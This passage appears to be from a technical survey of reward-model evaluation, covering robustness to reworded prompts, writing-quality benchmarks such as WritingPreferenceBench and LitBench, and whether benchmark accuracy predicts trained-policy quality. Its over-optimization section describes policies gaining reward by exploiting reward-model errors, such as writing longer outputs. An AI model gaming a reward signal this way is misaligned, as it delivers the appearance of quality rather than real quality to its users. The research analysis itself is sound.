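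where the tildes mark the reworded prompt and responses. Comparing rankings also cancels any harmless offset between the original prompt and the reworded one.

However, a model can pass even when wording strongly affects its rewards. Suppose it scores the better response 2.0 and the worse one 1.0, then 0.6 and −0.2 after both are reworded. It ranks them correctly both times. But if a policy wrote the better response in the new wording and the worse one in the original wording, best-of-N would compare 0.6 with 1.0 and choose the worse response. Wu and colleagues found large changes in reward even for some transformations that hardly affected accuracy, so they describe their accuracy results as a lower bound on the effect of this brittleness.

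### The answer format in the maths items

In RewardBench's maths pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the wrong solution always puts it under the heading "# Answer". A reward model could therefore rank every pair correctly by detecting the box, regardless of the maths.

Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the reasoning or the answers. The accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from just above 95% to 73%. A model that relied only on the format would have fallen from 100% to 0%, so this model must also have used other differences between the solutions.

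Under the bell-curve assumptions used for the rough estimate of RM-Bench's style effects, the two accuracies imply that the box contributed about 0.52 standard deviations to the score gap and the other differences about 1.13. If both solutions had used the same format, the model would have ranked about 87% of pairs correctly. Even this may overstate its ability to check maths, because the human-written and machine-written solutions also differ in style.

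The effect varied widely between models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 fell from 91% to 71%, but InternLM2-Reward rose from 94% to 95%. The clue in the benchmark was available to every model, but that doesn't show that any particular model used it.

### Training for similar scores on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used HelpSteer2, whose annotators had scored each response. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a larger language model, wrote a paraphrase ỹ of each response y. In simplified form, with s as the annotators' score, training minimised the average of

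$$\big(r(x, y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x, y) - r(x, \tilde{y})\big)^2$$

The added term penalizes any difference between the two rewards, and the team set its weight α to 10. They compared this regularized model with a standard one and with a third trained on the paraphrases as extra examples, each with the same score as its original.

| Items | Training | Original wording | After transformations | Drop |
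|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 |
| | Extra examples | 93.0% | 80.8% | 12.2 |
| | Regularized | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 |
| | Extra examples | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 |
| | Regularized | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 |
| | Extra examples | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 |
| | Regularized | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 |

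Regularization cut the drop on Chat almost in half. A developer who looked only at the original items would have rejected the regularized model, because it was 3.1 points less accurate on them than the standard model.

But the smaller drop overstates the improvement, because part of it comes from lower accuracy on the original items. On Chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points, of which 4.3 came from higher accuracy on the transformed items and 3.1 from lower accuracy on the originals. On Chat Hard, lower accuracy on the originals accounts for slightly more than half of the reduction. The regularized model was also less accurate than the standard one on transformed Safety items (73.1% against 75.3%).

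So which model is better depends on the text it will score. On a mix of original Chat items and items transformed like those in the benchmark, the regularized model would rank more pairs correctly once about 42% of them were transformed. That is a high share for most uses, since the transformations include ciphers and look-alike letters.

The regularized model's advantage mostly disappears on paraphrases alone. Subtracting each model's drop on paraphrases from its original accuracy gives about 89% for both models on Chat. On Chat Hard, it gives 64% for the standard model and 60% for the regularized one. Most of the benefit came from transformations the regularized model hadn't trained on. Wu and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that the training generalizes, but it also means the benefit depends on how often those transformations occur in practice.

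The team also used the models to choose the best of 64 responses to each prompt, and in one experiment trained a policy on the chosen responses. In comparisons judged by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the regularized model's outputs beat the standard model's up to 59% of the time. The same judge had generated the paraphrases, so the regularized model, unlike the standard one, had been trained on the judge's text, which could have given it an advantage. Comparing it with the model that used the same paraphrases as extra examples would have reduced this concern.

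Length doesn't seem to explain the result. When the team compared only outputs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens, the regularized model won 58% and 57% of comparisons in the two best-of-64 experiments, and 52% after policy training. Each figure comes from only 100 to 250 pairs, so the 52% could easily be due to chance.

### When rewording also changes quality

A drop in accuracy is a fault in the reward model only if the better response is still better after rewording. reWordBench doesn't guarantee this, particularly for automatic changes. Converting "Dolphin and shark" to speech and back produced "Dolphin in Shark", which no longer clearly names two animals. Deleting a random word could remove a "not". The team required a similarity score of at least 0.7 between the old and new texts for deletion, back-translation and speech conversion, but a sentence with its meaning reversed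 can still be very similar to the original.

Paraphrasing is riskier when the two responses differ only in a small detail, because the paraphrase may drop it. Wu and colleagues checked a small number of transformed texts and found them reasonable. They did not have people judge the full set of reworded pairs, so we don't know how much less accurate people would have been on those than on the originals.

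Faulty paraphrases are unlikely to explain the whole drop, though. Suppose that a share q of paraphrases removes the difference in quality, leaving even a good reward model to guess. A stable model with original accuracy a would then lose

$$q\,(a - 0.5)$$

To account for Skywork-Reward-Llama's entire drop in accuracy from 91% to 75%, paraphrasing would have to erase the difference in quality between the two responses in about 39% of pairs, or reverse it in about 20%. Errors this common seem likely to show up in even a small manual check.

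Some changes preserve meaning but require an extra skill. In one test, the prompt is in a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places, and the model must decode it before it can judge the answers. In the version that shifts letters by two places, the prompt printed in the paper wrongly gives the shift as 13. Failing these tests is weak evidence that a model would also fail on ordinary rewording. Another transformation puts the better answer in the prompt and tells the model to ignore it. The answer is still correct, but repeating text that the user said to ignore could look like a failure to follow instructions.

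### Training without paraphrases

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern about training in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. If a paraphrase accidentally changes the quality of an answer, training a reward model to score both versions alike teaches it to ignore a real difference.

Their method, Crome, uses a language model to list five qualities that matter, such as accuracy and relevance. The language model then rewrites responses to make one quality better or worse, and these pairs teach the reward model what to notice. To teach it what to ignore, Crome attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Since neither answers the new question, differences in length or format shouldn't decide the ranking. For a gap of Δ between the two rewards, the loss on a tie is

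$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is smallest when Δ is zero.

The data for reWordBench had not been released, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it with 23 transformations and newer language models. Their scores are not directly comparable with the originals. The table compares Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds training pairs using answers to other questions. All the models started from Gemma 2 9B. The pairwise models take both responses as input together and predict which is better.

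| Type of model | Training | Held-out agreement | RewardBench | Rebuilt reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Ordinary | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| | RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| | Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |
| Bradley-Terry | Ordinary | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| | RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| | Crome | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

Crome had the lowest held-out agreement in both groups and the highest accuracy on reworded pairs. The difference in agreement was about one point, but Crome beat ordinary training by 8 to 13 points on reworded pairs. Unlike the regularized model, Crome also improved accuracy on RewardBench's original items.

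Some of the gain depended on the language model that wrote the training pairs. The pairwise version of Crome beat RRM on reworded pairs by 8.0 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash and by 3.2 points with Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model.

Srivastava and colleagues also compared the responses that each reward model scored highest out of 32 samples. GPT-4 judged Crome's choice better 44.8% of the time and the ordinary model's better 21.9% of the time; the rest were ties. On school maths problems, where correctness doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, Crome's choices were right more often than the ordinary model's.

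### Measuring lost confidence

A reward model can become much less confident in the better response without reversing its ranking. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, measured this on RM-Bench, using ten changes to the prompts or responses. For each pair, they calculated the Bradley-Terry probability of the better response before and after the change. They then divided the average loss by the standard deviation of the losses:

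$$d = \frac{\text{mean}(P_{\text{before}} - P_{\text{after}})}{\text{SD}(P_{\text{before}} - P_{\text{after}})}$$

If the probability falls from 0.82 to 0.62, the ranking is still correct, but the loss of 0.20 counts.

On the chat items, replacing words in the responses with synonyms lowered confidence by a statistically significant amount in 20 of 26 models, and translating the responses did so in 22. Typos in the prompt did so in only 11. This agrees with the larger effect of paraphrases in reWordBench. However, RM-Bench's correct answers can depend on one exact term, such as "superposition" in the example about Schrödinger's cat. If a poor synonym makes that answer wrong, the model's confidence should fall.

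Zang and colleagues also conclude that reward models are more robust in maths and code than in chat. For code, this may only show that the models had little confidence to begin with, since many models rank RM-Bench's code pairs only slightly better than chance. Comparisons between models have the same problem. Starling-RM-34B had no significant loss on chat, yet did far worse than chance on RewardBench's off-topic pairs.

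### Rewording only the prompt

People often ask for the same thing in different words, and a reward model should choose the same response each time. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 sets of four responses in different styles. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that the response would suit best, then two paraphrases of that prompt. In one set about armed robbery, a short, formal response matches a request for a legal definition, while a long, casual one matches a request for an explanation for teenagers.

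A model counts as consistent on a prompt only if it ranks all four responses in the same order for all three wordings. The last row of the table is calculated for a model that ignores the prompt and always ranks the four responses the same way.

| Model and method | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four chosen | Same order for all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 (8B), scalar | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
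| Qwen3 (235B), ranks all four together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3 (235B), scores each separately | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks all four together | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scores each separately | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |
| Ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |

Skywork and the Qwen3 judge that ranked all four responses together were almost equally accurate, but Skywork was more than three times as consistent. DeepSeek-V3.2 became more consistent when it scored responses separately, although its accuracy fell almost to chance. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) describes a similar case among vision-language models that score sequences of actions. When only individual words in the instructions changed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most stable general-purpose model tested, but its scores were biased.

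RMGAP's consistency measure is stricter than best-of-N requires. A model that always picks the right response but swaps the third and fourth when the prompt is reworded counts as inconsistent, even though the chosen text is the same. A judge that writes out its ranking may also give different answers when it is run twice on the same prompt. Repeating each prompt unchanged would show how much of the inconsistency comes from the paraphrases.

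## Testing judgments of writing quality when errors and length are removed

Most constructed tests of reward models plant a mistake in a text, such as reversing two people's roles in a summary or adding a bug to a program, and count the version without the mistake as better. A reward model can do well on such tests even if it can't tell good writing from adequate writing. Suppose 80% of the pairs in a benchmark are decided by a mistake, and the texts in the other 20% differ only in how well they are written. A model that catches 95% of the mistakes and guesses on the writing-quality pairs will score about 86%.

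Writing quality is hard to test because one error-free text can be much better than another. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt for a poem about a grandmother's old refrigerator, which no longer cools and now serves as a cupboard. No program can check which of two competent poems is better, so the label has to come from readers, who may disagree.

### Pairs without obvious errors

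Ying and colleagues built WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese response pairs, to test judgments of writing quality alone. Two creative-writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories, including poems, science fiction, advertisements, meeting minutes and internet humour. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts, and 20 language models wrote five responses to each. An automatic screen then discarded about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the prompt.

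Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored responses from 0 to 3 after eight hours of training. A score of 3 was for original, publishable writing, 2 for competent but predictable writing, and 1 for formulaic writing. A pair of responses entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the pair passed a check for other differences, such as a large gap in length.

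The table shows how often some of the 21 tested models preferred the labelled winner. The untrained judges are general language models not trained specifically to judge.

| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| AceMath-7B | Scalar, made for maths | 46.8% | 53.5% |
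| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative, reasons first | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative, reasons first | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative, reasons first | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Untrained judge | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Untrained judge | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | Untrained judge | 48.1% | 42.0% |

The four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% over both languages, the 14 untrained judges 53.9%, and the three generative reward models about 65%. Ying and colleagues contrast the first two figures with 81.8% for generative reward models, but that is the best generative model's score in its better language.

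The results don't clearly support their suggestion that a model may need to reason explicitly before it can judge writing well. Two of the 7-billion-parameter generative models reason before giving a verdict, yet their English scores differ by 25 points. RM-Mistral-7B, which doesn't reason, did as well in English as the 14-billion-parameter generative model. Among the untrained judges, the correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy was only 0.08.

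The average for scalar models is also uncertain. AceMath and the larger Skywork model have identical English scores in all eight groups of genres, so one set of results was probably copied by mistake. Without those two sets, the average is 54.7%. RM-Mistral's 62.6% is about nine standard errors above chance, so scalar models don't all fail on these pairs.

Newer judges have not done much better. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, retested 263 of the pairs, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, GLM-5.1 59.1% and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning turned on, 63.9%. Giving the judges written criteria raised GPT-5.2 to 57.2% but made little difference to the other two. The standard errors are about 3 points.

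### Differences that remained

Despite the length check, the winners are longer. English winners average 1,450 words and losers 840, partly because some winners are very long; the medians are 962 and 792. If the lengths roughly follow log-normal distributions, a rule that always picks the longer text would be right on about 57% of the English pairs, and on somewhat more if responses to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths. This rule would score higher than three of the four scalar models. Length could explain several of the scores in the high fifties, but it can't plausibly explain a score of 81.8%.

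Half of the losing Chinese texts scored 1 or lower. Under the annotators' guidelines, a text that scores 1 has significant issues, such as awkward word choice or a subheading over every paragraph. This makes the models' low scores on Chinese more worrying, because the models often failed to prefer a good text even to a visibly flawed one.

The results for individual genres are too noisy to interpret. Nearly all the published scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so the genre probably has only 11 pairs. With that few pairs, random guessing would give a score with a standard error of 15 percentage points. Ying and colleagues nonetheless treat AceMath's scores of 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing as evidence of severe instability.

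Their main conclusion is that training mostly teaches reward models to detect errors. The results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B fit this well. It ranked 80.0% of RM-Bench's chat pairs correctly when both responses had the same style and one contained a factual error, but only about 53% of the writing pairs. However, the two benchmarks differ in many other ways, including text length. A more direct test would be to add a factual error to the winning text in each writing pair and check whether the models switched to the other one.

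### Reddit votes as labels

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its labels from reader votes on a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts. Each pair contains two stories written for the same prompt, and the one with more votes counts as better. The test set has 2,480 pairs of stories, all posted after the start of 2023, and the training set has 43,827 pairs of older stories.

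Votes depend on more than quality. A story posted early has more time to collect them, so the team kept only pairs in which the story with more votes was posted later. They also required each story to have at least 10 votes and the two vote counts to differ by at least 25%. In the remaining pairs, the story with more votes was longer 65% of the time. The team removed pairs until the longer story had more votes in half of them.

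These controls made the training data more useful. A small reward model trained on the filtered pairs outperformed one trained on a much larger set that ignored posting times. The model trained on the larger set levelled off at about 65% accuracy on the test pairs. A model trained without the length control levelled off at about 70% and was strongly biased toward longer stories.

| Model | Agreement with Reddit votes |
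|---|---|
| Best trained scalar model (8B) | 78% |
| Best trained generative model, verdict only | 78% |
| Trained generative model that reasons first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 73.1% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58.1% |

A scalar model did as well as any other here, and reasoning lowered accuracy, which is further evidence that judging prose doesn't require explicit reasoning. Models probably couldn't do well just by detecting errors. The team read 50 pairs, and the winners often had a surprising twist or a good joke, while the losers were often dry or confusing but didn't typically have grammatical mistakes.

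In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge that first writes criteria suited to the prompt, such as emotional resonance and conciseness for a wedding greeting. It reached 80.7% on LitBench. They compare this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.1%, but they trained their judge on LitBench's training pairs, so the fairer comparison is with the 78% reached by the earlier trained models. They also compare each trained judge only with its untrained version, so some or all of the 8B judge's gain, from 68.8% to 80.7%, may come from the training pairs rather than the criteria.

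The paper describes these percentages as agreement with other companies' language models. But its figures for Claude, GPT-4.1 and four other models exactly match LitBench's figures for agreement with Reddit votes, so the description is probably wrong.

### When people read the stories

Fein and colleagues also tested their reward model on stories written by language models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the 8B scalar model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Between 10 and 13 people then compared each pair. They chose the story the model had ranked best 57% of the time and the one it had ranked worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

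These were the pairs on which the reward model had the strongest preference, so 57% is a weak result. How weak depends on how much the readers agreed with each other. Leaving out the 2% who chose neither, the model's favorite won 58% of the votes. If readers split 58 to 42 on every pair, the model picked the more popular story every time and could not have done better. If they split 90 to 10, the share q of pairs on which it picked the more popular story satisfies

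$$0.9q + 0.1(1 - q) = 0.58$$

which gives q = 0.6. The model would then have picked the less popular story for 16 of the 40 prompts. In that case, the 58% would also have a standard error of about 6 points, and the result could easily be due to chance. The team collected enough votes on each pair to tell these cases apart, but the paper reports only the average.

The 78% figure measures the model's agreement with the combined votes of many readers, while the 57% figure measures its agreement with individual choices, which are harder to predict. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model judges machine-written stories less well.

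### A learned model as the reference

In their study of generative reward models, Raychev and colleagues used a learned judge instead of people as the standard of quality. They trained Qwen3-32B on 21,000 LitBench pairs, and it agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. They then used it to relabel other story pairs and trained smaller judges on those labels. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before giving a verdict agreed with the Qwen3-32B judge 83.2% of the time.

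That figure measures agreement with another model, so it can't be compared with the 78% or 80.7% above. If the small judge's disagreements with the reference model are unrelated to the reference model's errors, the judge would match the Reddit votes on only about 69% of pairs (0.79 × 0.832 + 0.21 × 0.168).

The same reference model rated the policies that the smaller judges trained. It usually preferred policies trained by judges that gave only a verdict, although judges that reasoned had agreed with it more often on fixed pairs. But the reference is a verdict-only Qwen3 model, so it may share the verdict-only judges' preferences. A different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred those from policies trained by verdict-only judges in 42 pairs, which is close to an even split. No people compared the stories, so the study can't show which policies' stories readers would prefer.

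In one setting, the reference rated a policy highly even though 94% of its stories began with the same line. A judge that is given only two stories at a time can't detect how common the line is, but a person who read several would quickly notice.

### Missed quality or differing tastes

A score near 50% could mean that a model misses qualities most readers recognize, or that readers don't agree enough for any model to do better. If readers split 55 to 45 on every pair, even a model that always chose the more popular text would match the majority of a three-person panel only 57% of the time. The scalar models' average of 52.7% would then be a reasonable result.

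Ying and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed, and their rules for choosing pairs don't show whether the annotators agreed more than they would by chance. Two of any three annotators must agree on which response is better, unless one of them gives both the same score. Requiring a gap in scores is stricter than requiring a majority, but large gaps can also arise by chance when there are many responses to choose from. If three annotators gave 85 responses random scores of 1, 2 or 3, about three responses would get a 3 from all of them.

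Random labels can't explain all the results, though. If the labels had no consistent pattern, every model would score about 50%, with a standard error of 1.4 points on the English pairs and 2 on the Chinese ones. But RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.8% in English, and o3 scored 42.0% in Chinese. o3's low score is also evidence of a pattern, because a model can score that far below chance only if its preferences consistently oppose the annotators'.

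This pattern may not reflect quality. The English labels come from four people who had discussed their disagreements during training, so a model could match the labels because its scores reflect that group's tastes. The order of the texts could also matter, because Ying and colleagues don't describe showing each pair in both orders. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Writing-Zero* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. If the preferred text usually came first, a judge with this bias would score above chance without recognizing quality.

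Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, also found scores below chance. They tested whether models could pick the best of four stories, so guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o scored 66.3%, the best result among existing models, but the reward model QRM-Llama3.1-8B scored 14.9%. For most items, however, four language models voted on the best story and people then checked the result. The labels may partly reflect language models' preferences, which could have helped GPT-4o.

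The LitBench results are better evidence that models miss preferences that readers share. Models trained on Reddit users' votes on older stories predicted votes on newer ones much more accurately than models of similar size without that training. But the trained models partly learned the taste of one forum, whose users LitBench describes as disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

Research on expert readers also suggests that some standards are shared. Fein and colleagues cite 1982 work by the psychologist Teresa Amabile, in which expert writers largely agreed when they ranked poetry and prose. Xia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty and others, in which stories by language models were three to ten times less likely to pass expert evaluation than stories by professional authors. But readers who agree that professionals write better than language models may still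 disagree about two competent machine-written stories, the comparison WritingPreferenceBench tests.

Overall, the evidence suggests that readers share some preferences a model could learn. It doesn't show how much of the remaining error comes from models failing to detect quality and how much from differences in readers' tastes.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

New judgments of the same pairs would help answer this. Readers could judge some pairs twice. Other readers, who had not seen the original labels or taken part in the annotators' training, could also judge the pairs.

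| Measurement | If readers share a standard | If readers have stable but different tastes | If readers choose almost at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same reader judges a pair again | Usually the same choice | Usually the same choice | Often a different choice |
| New readers judge the pair | Most agree with the label | They split | They split |
| A model learns from one reader's choices | It also predicts other readers | It predicts mainly that reader | It predicts nobody well |

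With 300 pairs, an agreement rate of about 80% would have a standard error of 2.3 points. If new readers matched the labels 80% of the time and a reward model matched them 53% of the time, the model would clearly be missing something that readers share. If new readers matched them only 55% of the time, the model's score would be weak evidence of how well it judges writing.

Professional editors and general readers should judge the pairs separately, because each group might agree internally but prefer different texts. A developer would then have to decide whose standard the reward model should follow. Public votes can't show whether the two groups differ. *EnGRICH*, for example, uses 1,959 pairs from a writing-quality benchmark by Chakrabarty and colleagues, but these pairs come from public votes on LM-Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

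Professional writers could create better-controlled pairs by editing passages. They would improve each passage without changing its plot or making it much longer, and other readers would compare the two versions without knowing which was edited. The summarization project did something similar with its edited summaries.

Xia and colleagues did the reverse for about 30,000 of their training pairs. They had a language model rewrite part of a human-written story, such as its ending, and labeled the original as better. This is cheaper than hiring editors, but a reward model could learn to recognize the language model's style instead of weaker writing. The team checked only 20 samples to see whether the originals were better. Even if they were better in all 20, as many as 14% of the pairs could have the wrong label, at 95% confidence.

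## Whether test results predict the quality of the trained model

Developers test reward models mostly to decide which one to train a policy with, so a test is useful for this if reward models that score higher on it produce better policies. Training with Shen and colleagues' more consistent reward model produced a chatbot that people found more useful, and a language-model judge preferred the outputs chosen with Wu and colleagues' regularized model. These results are encouraging, but each experiment compared very few reward models. Estimating how well a test score predicts policy quality requires many reward models and a way to measure the policies they produce.

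### Measuring the policy

The cheapest way is best-of-N, because it requires no training. But it can only choose among responses that the policy already writes, so it puts limited pressure on the reward model's weaknesses. A common formula for how far best-of-N moves from the original policy is

$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0 for two identical distributions. Going from 16 samples to 256 raises it only from 1.8 to 4.5.

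A full training run is closer to what developers do, but it costs much more. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 review, points out that the result also depends on the training algorithm, the policy's architecture and the amount of computation. A bad policy may therefore be the fault of the training run rather than the reward model. People who judge the policy may also make the same mistakes as the people who labelled the reward model's training data.

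To avoid paying for human judgments, researchers often choose one reward model as the "gold" standard and treat its scores as true quality. They can then score any number of responses. But the gold model makes errors, and the reward models under test may share them.

### Accuracy and policy quality under a gold standard

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts policy quality. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each on data with a different share of the labels flipped. They then used each model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations.

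The team measured each substitute's accuracy by how often it agreed with the gold model on RewardBench's pairs. They then used it to optimize a policy on RewardBench's prompts, either by best-of-N or by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They compared the gain with that of a policy optimized on the gold model itself:

$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

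J is the average gold reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimized with the substitute, and π* is the policy optimized with the gold model. If the average gold reward starts at 1.0 and rises to 2.4 with the substitute and to 3.0 with the gold model, the share is 1.4/2.0, or 0.7.

| Optimization | Rank correlation of accuracy with share of gain | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
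| Best-of-N | 0.753 | 0.752 |
| PPO | 0.610 | 0.640 |

The relationship is stronger than Wen and colleagues suggest when they call it weak. A correlation of 0.752 means that accuracy accounts for 57% of the variation in the share of gain, and a correlation of 0.640 means that it accounts for 41%. But some reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

The real relationship could be weaker than these figures suggest. All ten reward models started from the same model and were trained on the same kind of data, differing mainly in how many labels were wrong. Reward models from different developers also differ in which errors they make, and none of them resembles a human judge as closely as these ten resemble one another. On the other hand, the team used PPO without a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which probably made the result of that training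 harder to predict.

Accuracy on one type of prompt sometimes poorly predicted the gain on another. With best-of-N, the gain on maths prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on maths pairs, but 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on the other categories. With PPO, even maths accuracy had a correlation of only 0.15 with the gain on maths. The team suggests that different types of prompts affect one another during PPO training.

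They also tried using more responses per prompt. Going from two freshly sampled responses to five raised the rank correlation between accuracy and the best-of-N outcome from 0.635 to 0.656, and for PPO from 0.642 to 0.671. These gains are smaller than the variation between repeated samples of test responses. Using five responses also means labeling more comparisons. When they held the number of comparisons fixed, extra responses still helped for best-of-N but made no significant difference for PPO.

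### Over-optimization

A policy can gain reward while getting worse, because it learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. This is called over-optimization. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of 100 responses to a prompt. The reward model ranks 99 of them perfectly but gives the worst one the highest reward. It misranks only 99 of the 4,950 pairs, so its accuracy is 98%.

Best-of-N selects the bad response whenever it is among the samples, which is 2% of the time for N = 2, 15% for N = 16 and 92% for N = 256. If the worst response counts as 1 and the best as 100, the average quality of the chosen response rises from about 50 with one sample to 83 with eight, then falls to 52 with 64. Reinforcement learning without a penalty would push the policy towards writing the bad response every time.

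Random errors are less harmful. Wen and colleagues analyse a reward that equals the true quality plus independent noise, with both following bell curves. Let g be the share of any gain in reward that is a real gain in quality. Under their assumptions, a standard result for bell curves gives

$$g = \sin^2\big(\pi\,(\text{accuracy} - 0.5)\big)$$

where π is the number 3.14. At 60% accuracy, about 10% of the gain in reward is real. At 75% it is half, and at 90% it is about 90%. Choosing higher rewards never lowers average quality in this case, and accuracy determines everything.

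The experiments did not follow this pattern consistently. When the gold standard was the model trained on unflipped labels, quality hardly fell as best-of-N became more selective. When it was the model trained with 15% of labels flipped, quality fell noticeably for nearly all the substitutes, including some about as accurate as substitutes in the first case. Accuracy measures how often a substitute is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about the responses that the policy will move towards.

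*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not always produce policies with higher scores on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model gained reward by writing longer outputs, while one trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept a much more stable length. The policy trained with the larger reward model also scored higher on ArenaHard, even after a correction for style.

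### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can also train a policy badly without misranking anything. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a good, a middling or a bad answer, and two reward models score them as follows:

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| Middling | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Bad | 0.48 | 0.2 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 100% | 67% |
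| Reward variance | 0.0003 | 0.127 |

Reward variance is the average squared distance of the rewards from their mean, weighted by how often the policy writes each response. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, each response has an adjustable score, or logit, that determines its probability. The logit for response y changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where π(y) is the response's current probability and r̄ the policy's average reward. For the good answer, the rate is 0.0067 with Model A and 0.167 with Model B. The less accurate model therefore starts teaching the good answer 25 times faster.

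Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. To raise the average true quality by a given amount, training takes at least a time proportional to

$$V^{-1/3}$$

where V is the average reward variance for the starting policy. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. The result does not depend on accuracy, so even a perfectly accurate reward model can teach arbitrarily slowly.

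Multiplying all of Model A's rewards by 25 would remove its disadvantage in the example. Razin and colleagues therefore put all reward models on the same scale in their experiments. On that scale, a model has low variance if its large reward gaps are between responses that the policy rarely writes.

They trained policies from Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used ArmoRM as the gold standard. They trained five of their reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. For a sixth, they shrank the gaps between ArmoRM's rewards without changing their order.

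| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

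The sixth model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one imperfect reward model worked better than ArmoRM. Accuracy still mattered with longer training, because the gold reward levelled off sooner under imperfect models and sometimes fell.

After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The second correlation is negative because the experiment deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward model that improves the policy slowly. Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the five ordinary reward models in the same order, so the results for these five can't show which of the two matters. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94, but this is based on only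 six or seven reward models.

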